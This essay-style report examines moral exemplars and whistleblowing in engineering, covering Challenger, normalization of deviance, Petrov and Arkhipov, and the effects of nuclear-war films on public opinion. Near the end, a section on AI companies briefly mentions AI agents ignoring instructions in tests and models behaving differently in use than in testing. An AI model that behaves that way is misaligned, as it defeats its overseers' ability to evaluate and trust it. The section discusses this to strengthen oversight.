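| Comparison | Elevation | Voluntary work |
|---|---|---|
| Attainable stories and news | Higher for attainable stories | More after attainable stories |
| Unattainable stories and news | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Attainable and unattainable stories | No clear difference | Depends on the analysis |
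| People pupils knew and historical figures | No clear difference | More after discussing people they knew |

The last row shows that pupils found the historical figures harder to imitate, though they felt just as uplifted by them and thought them just as morally excellent. So a teacher who chooses stories by how much they move the class may choose figures that pupils find hard to imitate.

The pupils who discussed people they knew volunteered more, but they did not say they intended to. One explanation is that the lessons gave them practical information. If your teacher helps at a youth club, you learn that the club exists and takes volunteers. The increase came in youth, religious and arts organisations and not in general charities, which Han and colleagues think fourteen-year-olds find harder to join. With only four classes, one keen pupil who brought friends along could also have contributed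 to the increase. Every class discussed exemplars, so we can't tell whether the lessons about Mother Teresa did any good.

Even so, the results give some reason to doubt that Petrov is the best exemplar for engineers. He is foreign, seems to most students like a figure from the distant past, and is famous for something they will never have to do. A colleague who found a mistake in her own calculations last month and reported it would be closer to the exemplars Han and colleagues found effective, and she could also explain the reporting procedure.

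### Why colleagues may dislike a rebel

Someone who refuses to go along with a group is harder to like than someone who tutors children, because the refusal implies that the rest of the group should have refused too.

In one of the four studies in *The Rejection of Moral Rebels* (Monin, Sawyer and Marquez, 2008), some participants had to pick the likely culprit from pictures of burglary suspects. The task pointed to the only black man in the line-up. Participants then judged someone who had refused to choose and had called the task offensive. Those who had only watched preferred this rebel to someone who had accused the black suspect, but those who had accused him themselves disliked the rebel.

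In another of the studies, Monin and colleagues found that participants disliked the rebel partly because they expected the rebel to look down on them. Participants who had first described a trait or value important to them did not show this dislike, presumably because they felt less threatened.

These results would explain why a story can make people admire a rebel without making them kinder to rebels at work. People at a lecture about Challenger had no part in the decision to launch, so they can admire Boisjoly without thinking less of themselves. They might feel differently about a colleague who objects to something they approved last week.

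However, the evidence for this backlash is shaky. FORRT's *The rejection of moral rebels*, an entry in a database of repeated experiments, lists two attempts to reproduce the findings, in 2015 and 2023, and classes both as failures. The 2015 attempt had only 75 online participants. According to CMU Statistics' *Resenting moral rebels*, it repeated the experiment on whether thinking about one's own values makes people warm to the rebel, so it mainly tested the remedy for the backlash. Two failures are still a good reason not to treat the original result as settled.

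Some related evidence comes from a study of meat eaters. In *Do Gooder Derogation About Vegetarians*, Minson and Monin (2012) asked them for words they associated with vegetarians, and almost half gave at least one negative word. Meat eaters were also more negative about vegetarians after imagining how vegetarians would judge them. But vegetarianism is a long-running public argument, and meat eaters may have other reasons to dislike vegetarians.

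Organisations do not always punish objectors either. Wellman, Mayer and colleagues (2016) describe conflicting research, some of which suggests that colleagues may welcome an objection because it reaffirms values they share.

An objector may influence how people respond to her objection by showing that she doesn't despise those she disagrees with. If Ketov's account of B-59 is right, Arkhipov did this well, because he calmed his captain down and, as far as we know, didn't accuse him of nearly starting a war.

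### Twenty-four careers in computing

In *Craft and Reform in Moral Exemplars in Computing*, psychologist Chuck Huff and computer ethicist Simon Rogerson studied people known for behaving well over many years. They began with a panel of seven experts, who met in November 2002 to define a moral exemplar in computing. An exemplar had to show either a lasting commitment to moral ideals or lasting evidence of virtue in their work. They also had to act consistently with their ideals, be willing to risk their own interests, and tend to inspire others in the profession.

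The experts nominated 63 people from Britain, Scandinavia and the Netherlands. Huff and Rogerson contacted 35 of them and interviewed 24 about their lives. Most were retired or close to retirement, so they could describe whole careers.

The interviewees approached their work in two ways. Craftspersons focused on the needs of their systems' users and treated obstacles as puzzles to solve. Alan Newell, for example, designed hardware and software for disabled people, and his laboratory did some of the earliest work on predicting the word someone is trying to type. Reformers wanted to change the computing industry or society, and saw obstacles as resistance from people with other interests. Stephanie Shirley, for example, changed the industry by bringing many women into computing through her software company.

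Many of the exemplars combined the two approaches, but pure craftspersons outnumbered pure reformers. The craftspersons were more cheerful, because they could see that their work helped people. Reformers often felt like a minority in a hostile industry.

None of the exemplars mentioned a code of ethics, even when interviewers asked about their principles, although some had helped to write one. Huff and his colleagues think this is because they had practised acting on their principles until it became part of their skill. They later combined their findings into a model with four parts:

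- **Personality:** fairly stable traits, such as being conscientious or outgoing.
- **Identity:** how far someone's moral commitments are part of their sense of who they are.
- **Skills and knowledge:** what someone needs to know and be able to do in order to act on those commitments.
- **Moral ecology:** the surroundings in which they work, including colleagues, managers and the customs of the profession.

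Suppose an engineer suspects that a medical device sometimes gives the wrong dose. She keeps investigating after the deadline has passed because she is conscientious and thinks of herself as someone who protects patients. But she also has to know how to reproduce the fault and explain it to people who don't write software. Even then, she may fail if her manager punishes people who bring bad news. Most stories about exemplars focus on the engineer's character and leave out her skills and how her manager responds.

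The study can't show that any of the four parts causes good conduct, because Huff and Rogerson did not interview ordinary computing professionals for comparison. The exemplars also told their own life stories, and people can be generous to themselves when they do that. Huff and Rogerson found about as many exemplars in industry as in universities, and took this as a sign that neither drives out people with principles. But a panel that looks for good people in industry will find some even if most have left.

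The interviews are still a useful corrective to stories about a single refusal. A craftsperson who does her job well often prevents the crisis that would need a hero. If somebody in LeMessurier's office had questioned the bolts when the steel company first proposed them, there might have been no emergency in 1978, no welding at night, and no article in the *New Yorker*. Famous stories therefore probably give too much space to rescues and too little to careful work. Petrov did a craftsperson's work too, on the warning system's instructions.

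### Whom engineering students admire

When engineering students choose their own moral exemplars, many choose their parents. In *Examining the Characteristics and Traits of Young Engineers’ Moral Exemplars*, Carter and Claussen (2024) used interviews in which students at three American universities described someone with moral character or integrity. The students gave 112 interviews in their first year, 32 in their fourth year and 19 after they had started jobs or graduate study.

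In the first year, 39 per cent of the exemplars students chose were family members and 11 per cent were historical figures. First-year students rarely chose someone they knew through work, but by the fourth year such people made up 22 per cent of exemplars, the same share as family. After graduation, the engineers also named colleagues, but by then the interviewers were asking only about people the engineers knew personally.

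The students mostly admired people for being reliable and considerate. One described a team-mate on a project to bring electricity to a village in Zimbabwe, who insisted on finding out what the villagers wanted before anyone proposed a design. In the fourth-year interviews, 84 per cent described someone conscientious and 78 per cent someone agreeable. These people are closer to Huff's craftspersons than to the rebels in most ethics lectures. Perhaps students would admire rebels too if asked about courage, but they did not usually associate integrity with confronting a boss.

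The famous people first-year students named most often were George Washington, Abraham Lincoln and Elon Musk. Three students, all at the same engineering university, chose Musk and praised his vision. Carter and Claussen say that in 2016 Musk was seen as a philanthropist who used technology to benefit society, and that his public statements and political positions have since changed how people see him. They add that public figures may show a more acceptable version of themselves in public than they do in private.

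Zagzebski relies on reflection to correct admiration, but this is difficult in practice because it works only if we have the relevant facts. A student has very few facts about a celebrity. She knows much more about her father or her supervisor, whom she has seen on bad days.

But people can pick up bad habits from those close to them as easily as good ones. Han and colleagues cite research in which people were more likely to copy immoral behaviour from members of their own group than from outsiders. Normalization of deviance may spread this way. A new engineer at NASA who saw respected colleagues accept foam strikes on the shuttle would have had little reason to think the strikes were dangerous.

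### What happens in the classroom

Engineering students also meet exemplars in ethics courses, usually through case studies. *Personalizing Engineering Ethics through the Individual Stories of Engineers and People Impacted* (Bielefeldt, 2022) cites two surveys in which 67 and 81 per cent of teachers used case studies. But a 2019 review by Martin and colleagues, quoted in an article for SEFI, a European society for engineering education, found "little or no empirical evidence" that they are more effective than other methods. The article's contributor, from the University of Leeds, would keep case studies but add lectures, reading and written work, so that students don't conclude that thinking hard and talking to colleagues is all they can do about an ethical problem.

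Bielefeldt has taught ethics to first-year civil engineers in Colorado for over twenty years, and for most of that time students could choose an exemplar to write about. The most popular was LeMessurier, and others included Fred Cuny, who worked in humanitarian aid, and Inez Austin, an engineer who dealt with chemical hazards. Bielefeldt came to think many of these stories seemed dated.

From 2019 she also used a video in which members of the public described what engineers had done to their communities. One speaker, Lena Young-Green, told how an interstate highway had cut through her neighbourhood in Tampa. Bielefeldt judged that about six of the 30 students in the 2021 class connected emotionally with the video in their ethics assignment. Eleven discussed it in their final essays, where they could choose their own examples. One student wrote that hearing about the suffering first-hand made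 an emotionally compelling case for engineers to work more closely with the people their projects affect.

The video moved some students, and a good number remembered it. Bielefeldt's survey could not show whether it changed their attitudes, because only eight students answered at both the start and the end. There was also little room for improvement, since the class initially rated the importance of ethics for engineers at 6.6 out of 7.

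Some teachers test moral reasoning instead. At a liberal arts university in the United States, students in a modern physics course spent about three and a half weeks preparing a debate on the 1986 Chernobyl disaster. One group defended the Soviet state, another the power station's managers, and a third the reactor crew. No group had a hero to defend, and each had to justify its side's decisions using ethical theories and an engineering code of ethics, then answer questions from the others.

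Nine students took a test before and after the project. The test described six dilemmas and asked which considerations mattered most in each. Students scored higher if they gave more weight to general moral principles and less to considerations such as self-interest. Seven students' scores rose and two fell, with an average gain of about one point.

If each score were equally likely to rise or fall, a split at least as uneven as seven to two would happen about 18 per cent of the time, so the result could easily be chance. The instructor noted that the two students whose scores fell were the only ones who had not grown up speaking English. The other seven all improved, and seven scores would all move in the same direction by chance less than 2 per cent of the time. But leaving out the only two students who got worse, after seeing their scores, strongly favours finding an improvement. There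 was also no comparison class, so we don't know whether the students would have improved anyway.

The students loved the debate. Their ethical arguments, however, usually lacked depth, and the instructor sensibly concluded that enthusiasm was no proof of learning.

Even a large gain on such a test would not show what the students would do in a control room, which would have to be measured separately. Han and colleagues point to research showing that good moral judgement does not necessarily lead to good behaviour.

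Eric Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer showed in 2020 that teaching ethics can change what people do, though they tested an argument instead of an exemplar. They randomly assigned students in large philosophy classes in California to discuss the ethics of either eating meat or giving to charity. They then used campus restaurant receipts to track what the students bought when they did not think a teacher was watching. The share of meal purchases containing meat fell modestly, from 52 to 45 per cent, in the group that had discussed meat, and stayed at 52 per cent in the other group.

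None of the experiments on exemplars described here involved people who build AI systems. A similar experiment with engineers would be harder but possible, and an AI company would be a good place to run it. The company could randomly assign new engineers to hear about Petrov, about a colleague who had reported a fault, or about neither. Some months later, it could plant a harmless fault in a test system and see who reported it. It should also count false reports, because if a story made engineers raise the alarm at everything, their managers would soon start to ignore them.

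## Do hero stories hide the organisation?

Managers who hear many warnings struggle to know which ones to believe. Hans Mark, a former deputy head of NASA, took part in twelve decisions to launch a space shuttle, and each time some engineers opposed the launch because they feared a catastrophic failure. *Engineering Practice and Engineering Ethics* (Lynch and Kline, 2000) cites his experience and questions how teachers use the Challenger disaster of January 1986. The sociologist Diane Vaughan describes the disaster as a mistake that engineers and managers had been making together for years, whereas people usually tell it as a story of brave engineers and reckless managers.

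### The engineers who said no

The shuttle's booster rockets were built in segments, and two rubber O-rings, a primary and a backup, sealed each joint. When a booster ignited, the pressure pushed the metal slightly apart, and the rings had to spring back fast enough to keep the hot gas in.

In January 1985 Roger Boisjoly, Morton Thiokol's expert on these seals, inspected boosters that had flown after extreme cold in Florida. In two joints, gas had blown past the first ring and blackened the grease behind it. He suspected that the cold had stiffened the rubber. In laboratory tests, a ring at 75°F (24°C) lost contact with the metal for 2.4 seconds, while a ring at 50°F (10°C) lost contact for ten minutes, far longer than a booster burns.

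*Roger Boisjoly and the Challenger Disaster*, by Boisjoly, Curtis and Mellican, describes what happened to the engineer's warnings. (The first author is Russell Boisjoly, a professor of finance.) After Roger Boisjoly warned of a possible catastrophe in a July memo, Thiokol set up a team to fix the seals but gave it only five full-time engineers. One colleague began a memo with the word "HELP!" In October NASA let Boisjoly describe the joint to about 130 outside experts, on condition that he did not tell them how urgent the problem was. The engineers had requested tests on the rubber in September, but these had still not taken place on 13 January.

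On 27 January 1986, forecasters expected an overnight low of 18°F (−8°C) at the launch site. That evening Thiokol's engineers presented thirteen charts to NASA by teleconference, and Robert Lund, the company's vice president of engineering, recommended waiting until the seals were warmer than 53°F (12°C). A senior NASA official said he was appalled by the recommendation. Larry Mulloy, who ran NASA's booster project, asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April.

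Thiokol's staff left the call to talk among themselves. Boisjoly laid out photographs of the damaged joints and his colleague Arnie Thompson tried to sketch the problem, but they gave up when they saw that nobody was listening. A senior vice president told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then voted to launch.

When the shuttle cleared the tower the next day, a colleague whispered to Boisjoly that they had "just dodged a bullet", because they had expected the seals to fail at ignition. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds into the flight. Boisjoly gave his memos to the presidential commission investigating the accident. Thiokol took him off its own investigation and kept him away from the redesign of the seals, and that July he asked for extended sick leave. In 1988, according to the Online Ethics Center, he received an award from the American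 Association for the Advancement of Science.

Told this way, the case is about duty. The American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE, 2013) asks what ethical lessons can be learned from the actions of Thiokol's senior managers, and answers with its code's rule that engineers must put public safety first.

### How the danger came to look normal

In *Theorizing disaster*, Vaughan (2004) recalls that she chose Challenger as an example of misconduct by an organisation because the commission had reported that NASA's managers broke their own rules. In the thirteenth month of her research, she checked the three most controversial alleged violations against NASA's procedures and found that all three actions had followed the rules. She dropped her hypothesis and began again, reconstructing every decision about the boosters from 1977 to 1985. In her 1996 book, *The Challenger Launch Decision*, she concludes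 that the launch was a mistake rather than misconduct.

She called the process behind it the normalization of deviance. It had five steps, which NASA and Thiokol repeated for years:

1. Engineers found a sign of danger, such as gas damage to a ring.
2. They officially recorded it as a problem.
3. They studied the evidence and usually found an explanation or a fix.
4. They officially accepted the risk that remained.
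5. The shuttle flew and came back.

The next time they found damage, they compared it with the damage they had already accepted instead of with the original standard. Suppose each review accepts damage up to 10 per cent worse than the previous review's limit. After ten reviews the limit is about 2.6 times the original (1.1^10), although no single review raised it by more than 10 per cent.

The engineers could not watch the seals during a flight, so they had to wait for the boosters to come back to learn whether a fix, such as adding heat-resistant putty, had worked. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* explains that because the shuttle kept returning, the repairs seemed to work and NASA came to see the problem as an acceptable risk. Survival also falsely reassured people in the near-miss experiments, but NASA put that reassurance into the official record and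 used it as the starting point for the next review.

Vaughan accepts that NASA was under pressure to keep to its schedule and that information got stuck in separate parts of the organisation, but she thinks these conditions shaped what people honestly believed was safe. She can therefore explain the accident without assuming that anyone was wicked. This matters for preventing accidents, because a manager who knows he is gambling with seven lives may stop if somebody confronts him, but if he sincerely thinks the risk is acceptable, others have to be able to show him that he is wrong.

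### Why the engineers lost the argument

By January 1986 Boisjoly and his colleagues had to overturn a judgement that Thiokol's own engineers had helped to make, and NASA expected numerical evidence. They said that cold made the leaks worse, but Mulloy replied that gas had also blown past a ring on a flight at 75°F. Boisjoly knew that the leak on the cold flight had been worse because it had left jet-black grease instead of grey, but a sceptic would see this as an opinion about photographs.

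Edward Tufte, an expert on displaying data, later argued that the engineers could have won the argument with a single graph of damage against temperature for every flight. In the figures published after the accident, all four flights with seals colder than 65°F had damage, as did three of the nineteen warmer ones. If temperature made no difference, the chance of all four coldest flights being among the seven damaged ones would be about 0.4 per cent (7/23 × 6/22 × 5/21 × 4/20). The pattern is obvious across all the flights but hard to see in the damaged ones alone.

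Robison, Hoeker and Young (2002), writing with Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, reply that the engineers could not have drawn this graph, because they had tried and failed to get the temperatures for all the flights. The engineers made the simpler argument that nobody had flown the boosters at temperatures anywhere near this low, and that the coldest flight so far had come closest to disaster.

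That seems like a good enough reason to wait, and NASA's own limits also supported waiting. During the call, one official objected to the 53°F minimum because the boosters were qualified down to 40°F, but the launch forecast was 26°F to 29°F, which was too cold by either figure. This is the best evidence against the view that the engineers simply lacked an acceptable case.

The participants also disagreed about who had to prove what. Boisjoly felt that NASA, which normally made contractors prove that a launch was safe, had suddenly asked them to prove it was unsafe. Lynch and Kline, following Vaughan, think that NASA challenged every recommendation equally hard, and that the challenge felt different this time because Thiokol had always recommended launching before. They point out that the managers were engineers by training, and that a "management decision" was the usual way to settle a technical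 disagreement. One witness remembered that Lund turned to the engineers for something to strengthen their case and nobody spoke. But when the evidence is thin, a customer ought to demand more proof for whichever answer would do more harm if wrong, and NASA did not do this.

### Learning to notice drift

Lynch and Kline think that teachers who present Challenger as a story of heroic resistance promote "crisis ethics rather than preventative ethics". Students learn what to do when a manager tells them to ignore a danger, as if "corporate evil will enter the stage like Darth Vader". But in 1985 the hard part was noticing that each small, reasonable decision made the next one easier. An engineer who expects a confrontation may not notice this gradual process, which can go on for several years without one.

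They add that figures like Boisjoly are often tragic and rarely make students want to live as they did. People remember Boisjoly for his integrity, but he did not solve the problem. Resistance also cannot be the general answer, because if engineers had called the press before each of Mark's twelve launches, people would soon have stopped listening.

Lynch and Kline use the DC-10 airliner to show what they would teach instead. In 1972, a DC-10's cargo door blew open over Ontario and damaged the controls, but the crew landed safely. Dan Applegate, an engineer at the subcontractor Convair, wrote a memo asking his company to press the manufacturer for a redesign, and his managers refused. In 1974, a door blew out on another DC-10 near Paris, and all 346 people aboard died.

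Lynch and Kline would have students read Convair's contract as well as Applegate's memo. A teacher who used only the memo might ask whether Applegate should have gone to the newspapers. The contract made Convair responsible for late changes to the design, which gave its managers a reason to keep quiet. Engineers often help to negotiate such contracts, so one of them might have prevented the conflict years earlier by objecting to a clause about costs, though that would have made a less interesting story.

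TU Delft's *The Challenger launch decision* similarly has students act out the teleconference, each with limited information and a fixed rank, and try to forget how the launch ended. This should protect them from outcome bias, and some may vote to launch.

### Someone signed the form

Boisjoly, Curtis and Mellican wrote before Vaughan's book appeared, but they already opposed the view that the system was to blame. They argue that organisations do not act apart from the people in them, and that someone inside a powerful organisation has more responsibility than usual because her decisions affect more people. They warn that if investigators attribute every bad decision to a process, people will learn to use the process as an excuse and will make worse decisions.

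Their main example is Mulloy, who did not tell his superiors that Thiokol's engineers had opposed the launch. He told the commission that this was "a Level III issue", meaning one for his own level of the hierarchy, and that it broke no launch rule. No launch rule covered the temperature of the joints, so by that standard no concern about it could ever have reached his superiors, though he still had the authority to call them.

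Vaughan's research only partly weakens this criticism. She may well be right that the managers followed the rules, but that does not settle whether Mulloy acted well. An expert had just told him that the crew might die. He could have believed the expert was wrong and still thought that his superiors should know. Roger Boisjoly never accepted that the launch decision was an innocent mistake, and in a later account he called it "irresponsible".

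Some evidence also suggests that engineers need to hear about personal responsibility. Grohman, Gans and colleagues (2020), in *Engineering Ethics as an Expert-Guided and Socially-Situated Activity*, observed university engineering laboratories and never heard the members bring up ethics or social effects on their own, even in a project on a medical device. When the researchers started a discussion, many members said such questions were mostly up to the managers. A course that taught these students only about systems might confirm this view.

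The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Lynch and Kline call Boisjoly's conduct heroic and do not want to discourage whistleblowing. They mainly want engineers to use their conscience earlier, on decisions that don't yet look like moral ones. An individual engineer would have to do this every week, which is more demanding than the heroic version.

### Accidents without villains, and recoveries with heroes

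Safety researchers have argued for forty years about the roles of people and systems in accidents. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow claimed that some accidents follow from the structure of a technology, however good its operators are. A system is at risk if its parts both interact in ways that designers did not foresee and operators can't see, and are tightly coupled, so that one failure leads to the next before anybody can step in. Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they are built into the system, even if they are rare. Adding safety devices may not help, because each device is another part that can interact with the rest.

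The political scientist Scott Sagan found a good example from the Cuban Missile Crisis. A guard in Minnesota shot at a figure climbing a fence, which turned out to be a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm that also rang at other bases. At a base in Wisconsin, the alarm, which was meant to make the base safer, had been wired wrongly and sounded the order for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. An officer drove onto the runway to stop them.

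Perrow did not think Challenger was this kind of accident. He objected that Vaughan should have attributed the disaster to power rather than culture, since executives had overruled engineers who knew better. So on Challenger, the best-known structural theorist agreed more with Boisjoly than with Vaughan.

In the 1980s another group of researchers, at Berkeley, asked why some organisations that do dangerous work have so few accidents. The group, which included Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear power station. On a carrier, senior officers normally make the decisions, but during busy flight operations whoever knows most makes them, and even a junior sailor can stop a landing that looks unsafe. In one much-repeated case, a sailor on the USS *Carl Vinson* reported that he had lost a tool on deck, where an engine might suck it in. The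 ship sent its aircraft to bases on land until the crew found the tool, and the next day his commanders praised him at a ceremony.

This is also a hero story, but the organisation wrote it, and its lesson is to admit mistakes. Sagan doubted that such habits are enough. He expected American nuclear forces to confirm the optimistic view, but he found many near misses that fitted Perrow's view better. The Berkeley group had also chosen organisations with good records, so it is hard to tell whether less successful ones had the same habits.

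The psychologist James Reason connected the two kinds of story. He compared an organisation's defences to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes that open and close. Some holes come from operators' mistakes, and others from decisions that designers and managers made years earlier. An accident happens when the holes line up. Reason spent most of his career studying how people make these holes, but in *The Human Contribution* (2008) he argued that people also fill them, in what he called "heroic recoveries".

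One of his cases is United Airlines Flight 232, another DC-10. In July 1989 its tail engine broke up and cut all three hydraulic systems, so the pilots had to steer by changing the power of the two remaining engines. Of the 296 people aboard, 184 survived the crash landing in Iowa. Dennis Fitch, an instructor who happened to be a passenger, worked the throttles. He had practised flying this way in a simulator after a similar failure destroyed a Japanese airliner in 1985. The captain, Al Haynes, gave much of the credit to training that had taught crews to share ideas instead of leaving everything to the captain.

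Fitch was on board by luck, but his skill came from studying an earlier accident, and the crew used it because the airline had trained them to accept help. To explain how the plane reached the runway, a writer has to describe both what Fitch and the crew did in the cockpit and the study and training that made the recovery possible.

### What a Petrov needs

Beatrice Fihn made the political version of this objection in her remark about luck and heroes at Petrov's award ceremony in 2018. She added, in a passage published by the Future of Life Institute, that no one person or country should have such control over everybody's lives.

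She is right that heroes are an unreliable safeguard. If officers correctly reject 95 per cent of false alarms and nobody else checks the alarms, the chance that at least one false alarm in twenty gets through is about 64 per cent (1 − 0.95^20). But none of the nine nuclear-armed states had joined the treaty she was campaigning for, and as long as the weapons exist, someone has to judge the alarms. A government would increase the danger if it took her remark as a reason to remove the officer but kept the missiles.

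So it is worth asking what let Petrov and Arkhipov do what they did, and what Boisjoly lacked.

| | Petrov | Arkhipov | Boisjoly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discretion | His centre's job included checking alarms | He was the brigade's chief of staff, so the captain had reason to listen | He could advise, but four managers decided |
| Knowledge | He had helped to write the instructions | He saw that the Americans were signalling | He knew the seals well but was missing test results and temperatures |
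| Time | Minutes | Minutes, because a blocked stairway delayed the captain | About a day after the forecast, though he had warned for a year |
| Protection | His superiors reprimanded him for gaps in his log | His commanders left the incident out of their report | His company sidelined him after he testified |

Discretion matters most, because people with no say can do little with what they know. In the popular version, as told by Davey (2017), Arkhipov had a formal veto. A veto is better to copy than a personality because an organisation can write it into its rules. Like the sailor's power to stop a landing, it can only prevent an action, so giving it to more people does not make it easier to start a war.

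None of the three had much protection when they acted, which is partly why we admire them. An organisation should not count on people acting without it. Hero stories leave out the officers who keep quiet, and there may be several of them for every one who reports his doubts and takes the reprimand.

### Are AI companies drifting?

Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, apply Vaughan's idea to the leading AI companies. They compare these companies with the organisations behind Challenger, Three Mile Island and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, looking for four things: pressure to produce, false confidence from past success, information that does not reach the people who need it, and oversight that loses its independence. They think all four are present in the AI companies. On oversight, for example, Boeing employees did much of the work of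 certifying the 737 MAX for the American regulator, and AI companies largely write, apply and enforce their own safety policies.

Their evidence is suggestive at best. They point to safety researchers who resigned, gaps between models' test results and their behaviour in use, and the Hugging Face breach. They admit that the same evidence would also fit companies learning under difficult conditions, and that "consistency is not proof". All three of their historical cases ended in disaster, so the comparison can't show how often organisations with these problems avoid disaster.

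Deviance is also harder to define in AI. An engineer can measure the damage to an O-ring and compare it with a specification, but there is no agreed specification for how often an AI agent may ignore its instructions in a test. Barkett and colleagues think the lack of one makes matters worse, because whatever companies already do becomes the standard.

They suggest that researchers could find out by tracking every change to the companies' safety policies. If the companies are learning, the changes should follow new information about safety, and if they are drifting, the rules should loosen when a competitor gets ahead. This would be worth doing, although the two explanations would be hard to tell apart when a rival's new model brings competition and new safety information in the same week, as may happen.

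Barkett and colleagues also recommend changes that would give a worried employee some of what Boisjoly lacked. Companies would have to record safety objections, answer them in writing and pass them to someone outside the chain of managers who want to release the product. Staff could report problems anonymously and without blame, and the people who could halt a release would be different from those who could approve it. Under such rules at NASA, the engineers' objection would have gone past Mulloy to people who could have stopped the launch. Judging by Mark's experience, those people would also have received an objection before all the other launches, and would have needed a way to tell that this one was different.

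## What do films, books and warnings do to public views of nuclear and AI risk?

On 20 November 1983, between 80 and 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas and Missouri. Campaigners for a freeze on nuclear weapons hoped the film would win support for their cause, and conservatives feared it would. Surveys suggest it made people gloomier but didn't change their minds about weapons policy.

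### A hundred million viewers

Many people expected *The Day After* to cause panic. According to *Remember! It's Only a Movie!* (Overpeck, 2012), some psychiatrists advised Americans not to watch the film alone, and doctors who opposed nuclear weapons cleared their schedules for the following day. But the telephone helplines stayed mostly quiet. Some viewers were badly upset, others were bored, and one student later called the film a flop.

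Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986), in *Before and after the day after*, telephoned random samples of Americans on the same evening, before and after the broadcast of *The Day After*. They found that the film did not transform views of nuclear war or weapons, and they saw no sign of a new protest movement in messages to the White House, Congress and antinuclear groups. The one surprise was that the film helped Ronald Reagan, perhaps because frightened people tend to rally round their president.

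Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, found much larger effects. They surveyed households two weeks before the film aired and again afterwards. In the second survey, people thought they were less likely to survive a nuclear war, had less desire to survive one, and felt less able to help prevent one. Yet they were more likely to say they would act to oppose nuclear war, especially if they had watched the film.

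These results are compatible because the researchers asked about different things. Schofield and Pavelchak measured feelings and intentions, and they thought the opinion polls had missed the film's effects by focusing on government policy. A viewer who sees Kansas City burn may become more afraid of nuclear war without learning whether a freeze or a larger arsenal is more likely to prevent it. George Shultz, the Secretary of State, appeared on ABC right after the film to explain that preventing such a war was the whole purpose of American policy.

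The film could therefore support either side. Overpeck describes two families whom a news programme interviewed about it. The family that supported nuclear deterrence called the film propaganda, and the family that wanted a nuclear freeze hoped it would make people less complacent. Neither family could name a scene it agreed or disagreed with.

Schofield and Pavelchak found many of the same changes in people who had watched the film and people who had not. They attributed the changes in non-viewers to publicity, which is plausible because the film had been in the news for weeks. But Soviet negotiators walked out of talks on nuclear missiles in Europe three days after the broadcast, and this may also have made people gloomier. Crossen and colleagues mostly avoided this problem by finishing their study in one evening, though they could not detect effects that took longer to appear.

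The film also came after public fear had begun to decline. In a master's thesis, Powell uses surveys from the 1980s to show that expectations of nuclear war peaked in 1982. In one poll from late 1981, three-quarters of Americans expected a nuclear war within a few years. Overpeck concludes that the nuclear debate shaped the film and people's reactions to it, and that the film did little to change the terms of the debate.

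### One viewer at Camp David

Reagan saw *The Day After* on 10 October, more than a month before the public did. He wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed", and that America had to do all it could to have a deterrent and make sure there was never a nuclear war.

People who think the film changed history usually mean that it changed Reagan, and the Future of Life Institute gave the film-makers its 2023 award partly for this reason. Craig (2023), in *The Day After*, argues that the events of autumn 1983, including the film, led to "a stark reversal in Reagan's rhetoric and policy". In January 1984 Reagan gave a conciliatory speech about the Soviet Union, and in 1987 he and Mikhail Gorbachev signed a treaty abolishing a class of missiles.

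Reagan's diary is good evidence that the film moved him, but not that it changed his policy. He still sent new missiles to Europe that November, and he already believed the lesson he drew about deterrence. Overpeck finds that the film had no immediately noticeable effect on Reagan's foreign policy, although Reagan did want faster research on missile defence once he learned that some officers thought a nuclear war could be won.

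Several other events that autumn could have changed Reagan's mind. In September a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner. In October Reagan received a briefing on American nuclear war plans, and in November the Soviet military seems to have feared that a NATO exercise was cover for a real attack. He had also hoped to get rid of nuclear weapons long before he saw the film. The film probably added to his worries, but we can't know what he would have done without seeing it.

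Nicholas Meyer, the film's director, has said that a popular story about Reagan's response to it is a myth. In the story, Reagan sent Meyer a telegram after one of his summits with Gorbachev to say that the film had played a part. The story makes the evidence of the film's influence seem stronger than it is.

There is better evidence that *WarGames* influenced policy. According to the journalist Fred Kaplan's book *Dark Territory* (2016), Reagan watched the film at Camp David in June 1983. A few days later he asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether somebody could really break into the military's most sensitive computers. Vessey reported a week later that the problem was much worse than the president thought. In September 1984, after more than a year of work by officials, Reagan signed a directive on the security of government computers and communications.

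In this case we can trace how the film led to a question, an investigation and a new policy. Experts had known about the danger for years. Willis Ware, an engineer at the RAND Corporation, had written about it in 1967, and the film's screenwriters consulted him. The film mainly prompted a president to ask about a problem that his own government already understood. It had much less influence on the resulting policy, which gave the National Security Agency so much power over civilian computers that Congress passed a law in 1987 to take some of it back.

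A film can therefore matter even if opinion polls hardly change, provided that someone with power sees it and asks a good question. But campaigners can't rely on this. Reagan, a former actor, liked to watch films at weekends, and another president might not have seen the film.

### Facts about nuclear war

Researchers have more recently tested short messages instead of whole films. In 2023, Paul Ingram of the University of Cambridge surveyed about 3,000 people in Britain and the United States on how their governments should respond to an imaginary Russian nuclear attack on Ukraine. Half of them also saw graphics explaining nuclear winter. Support for nuclear retaliation was 16 per cent lower among Americans who saw the graphics than among those who did not, and 13 per cent lower among Britons. Fewer than one in five people supported retaliation to begin with, so the differences were only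 a few percentage points.

Nuclear winter may be a persuasive subject because it would also harm the side that fires the missiles. Many people in the experiment about bombing an Iranian city cared mostly about their own side, and people like them will probably pay more attention to a failed harvest at home than to deaths abroad.

Opposing arguments can weaken the effect of such messages. Stephen Herzog and colleagues found that most Americans supported the treaty banning nuclear weapons, but that support fell when people heard the government's arguments against it. An experiment that presents only one side therefore probably overestimates how much a message would change people's views in a real debate.

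No published experiment seems to have tested how the story of Petrov or Arkhipov affects people. People have told the Petrov story for over twenty years to make others take nuclear war seriously, and an experiment to test whether it works would cost little. The evidence on *The Day After* suggests that researchers should ask separately about fear, estimates of likelihood, support for policies and willingness to act, because a story can change some of these without changing the others.

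### Do catastrophe stories crowd out other worries?

In 2018 the political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter published a survey of Americans' attitudes to "killer robots", weapons that choose and attack targets by themselves. Respondents who had watched more films about frightening armed machines were more opposed to these weapons. The films may have influenced them, but people who already worry about technology may also be more interested in such films.

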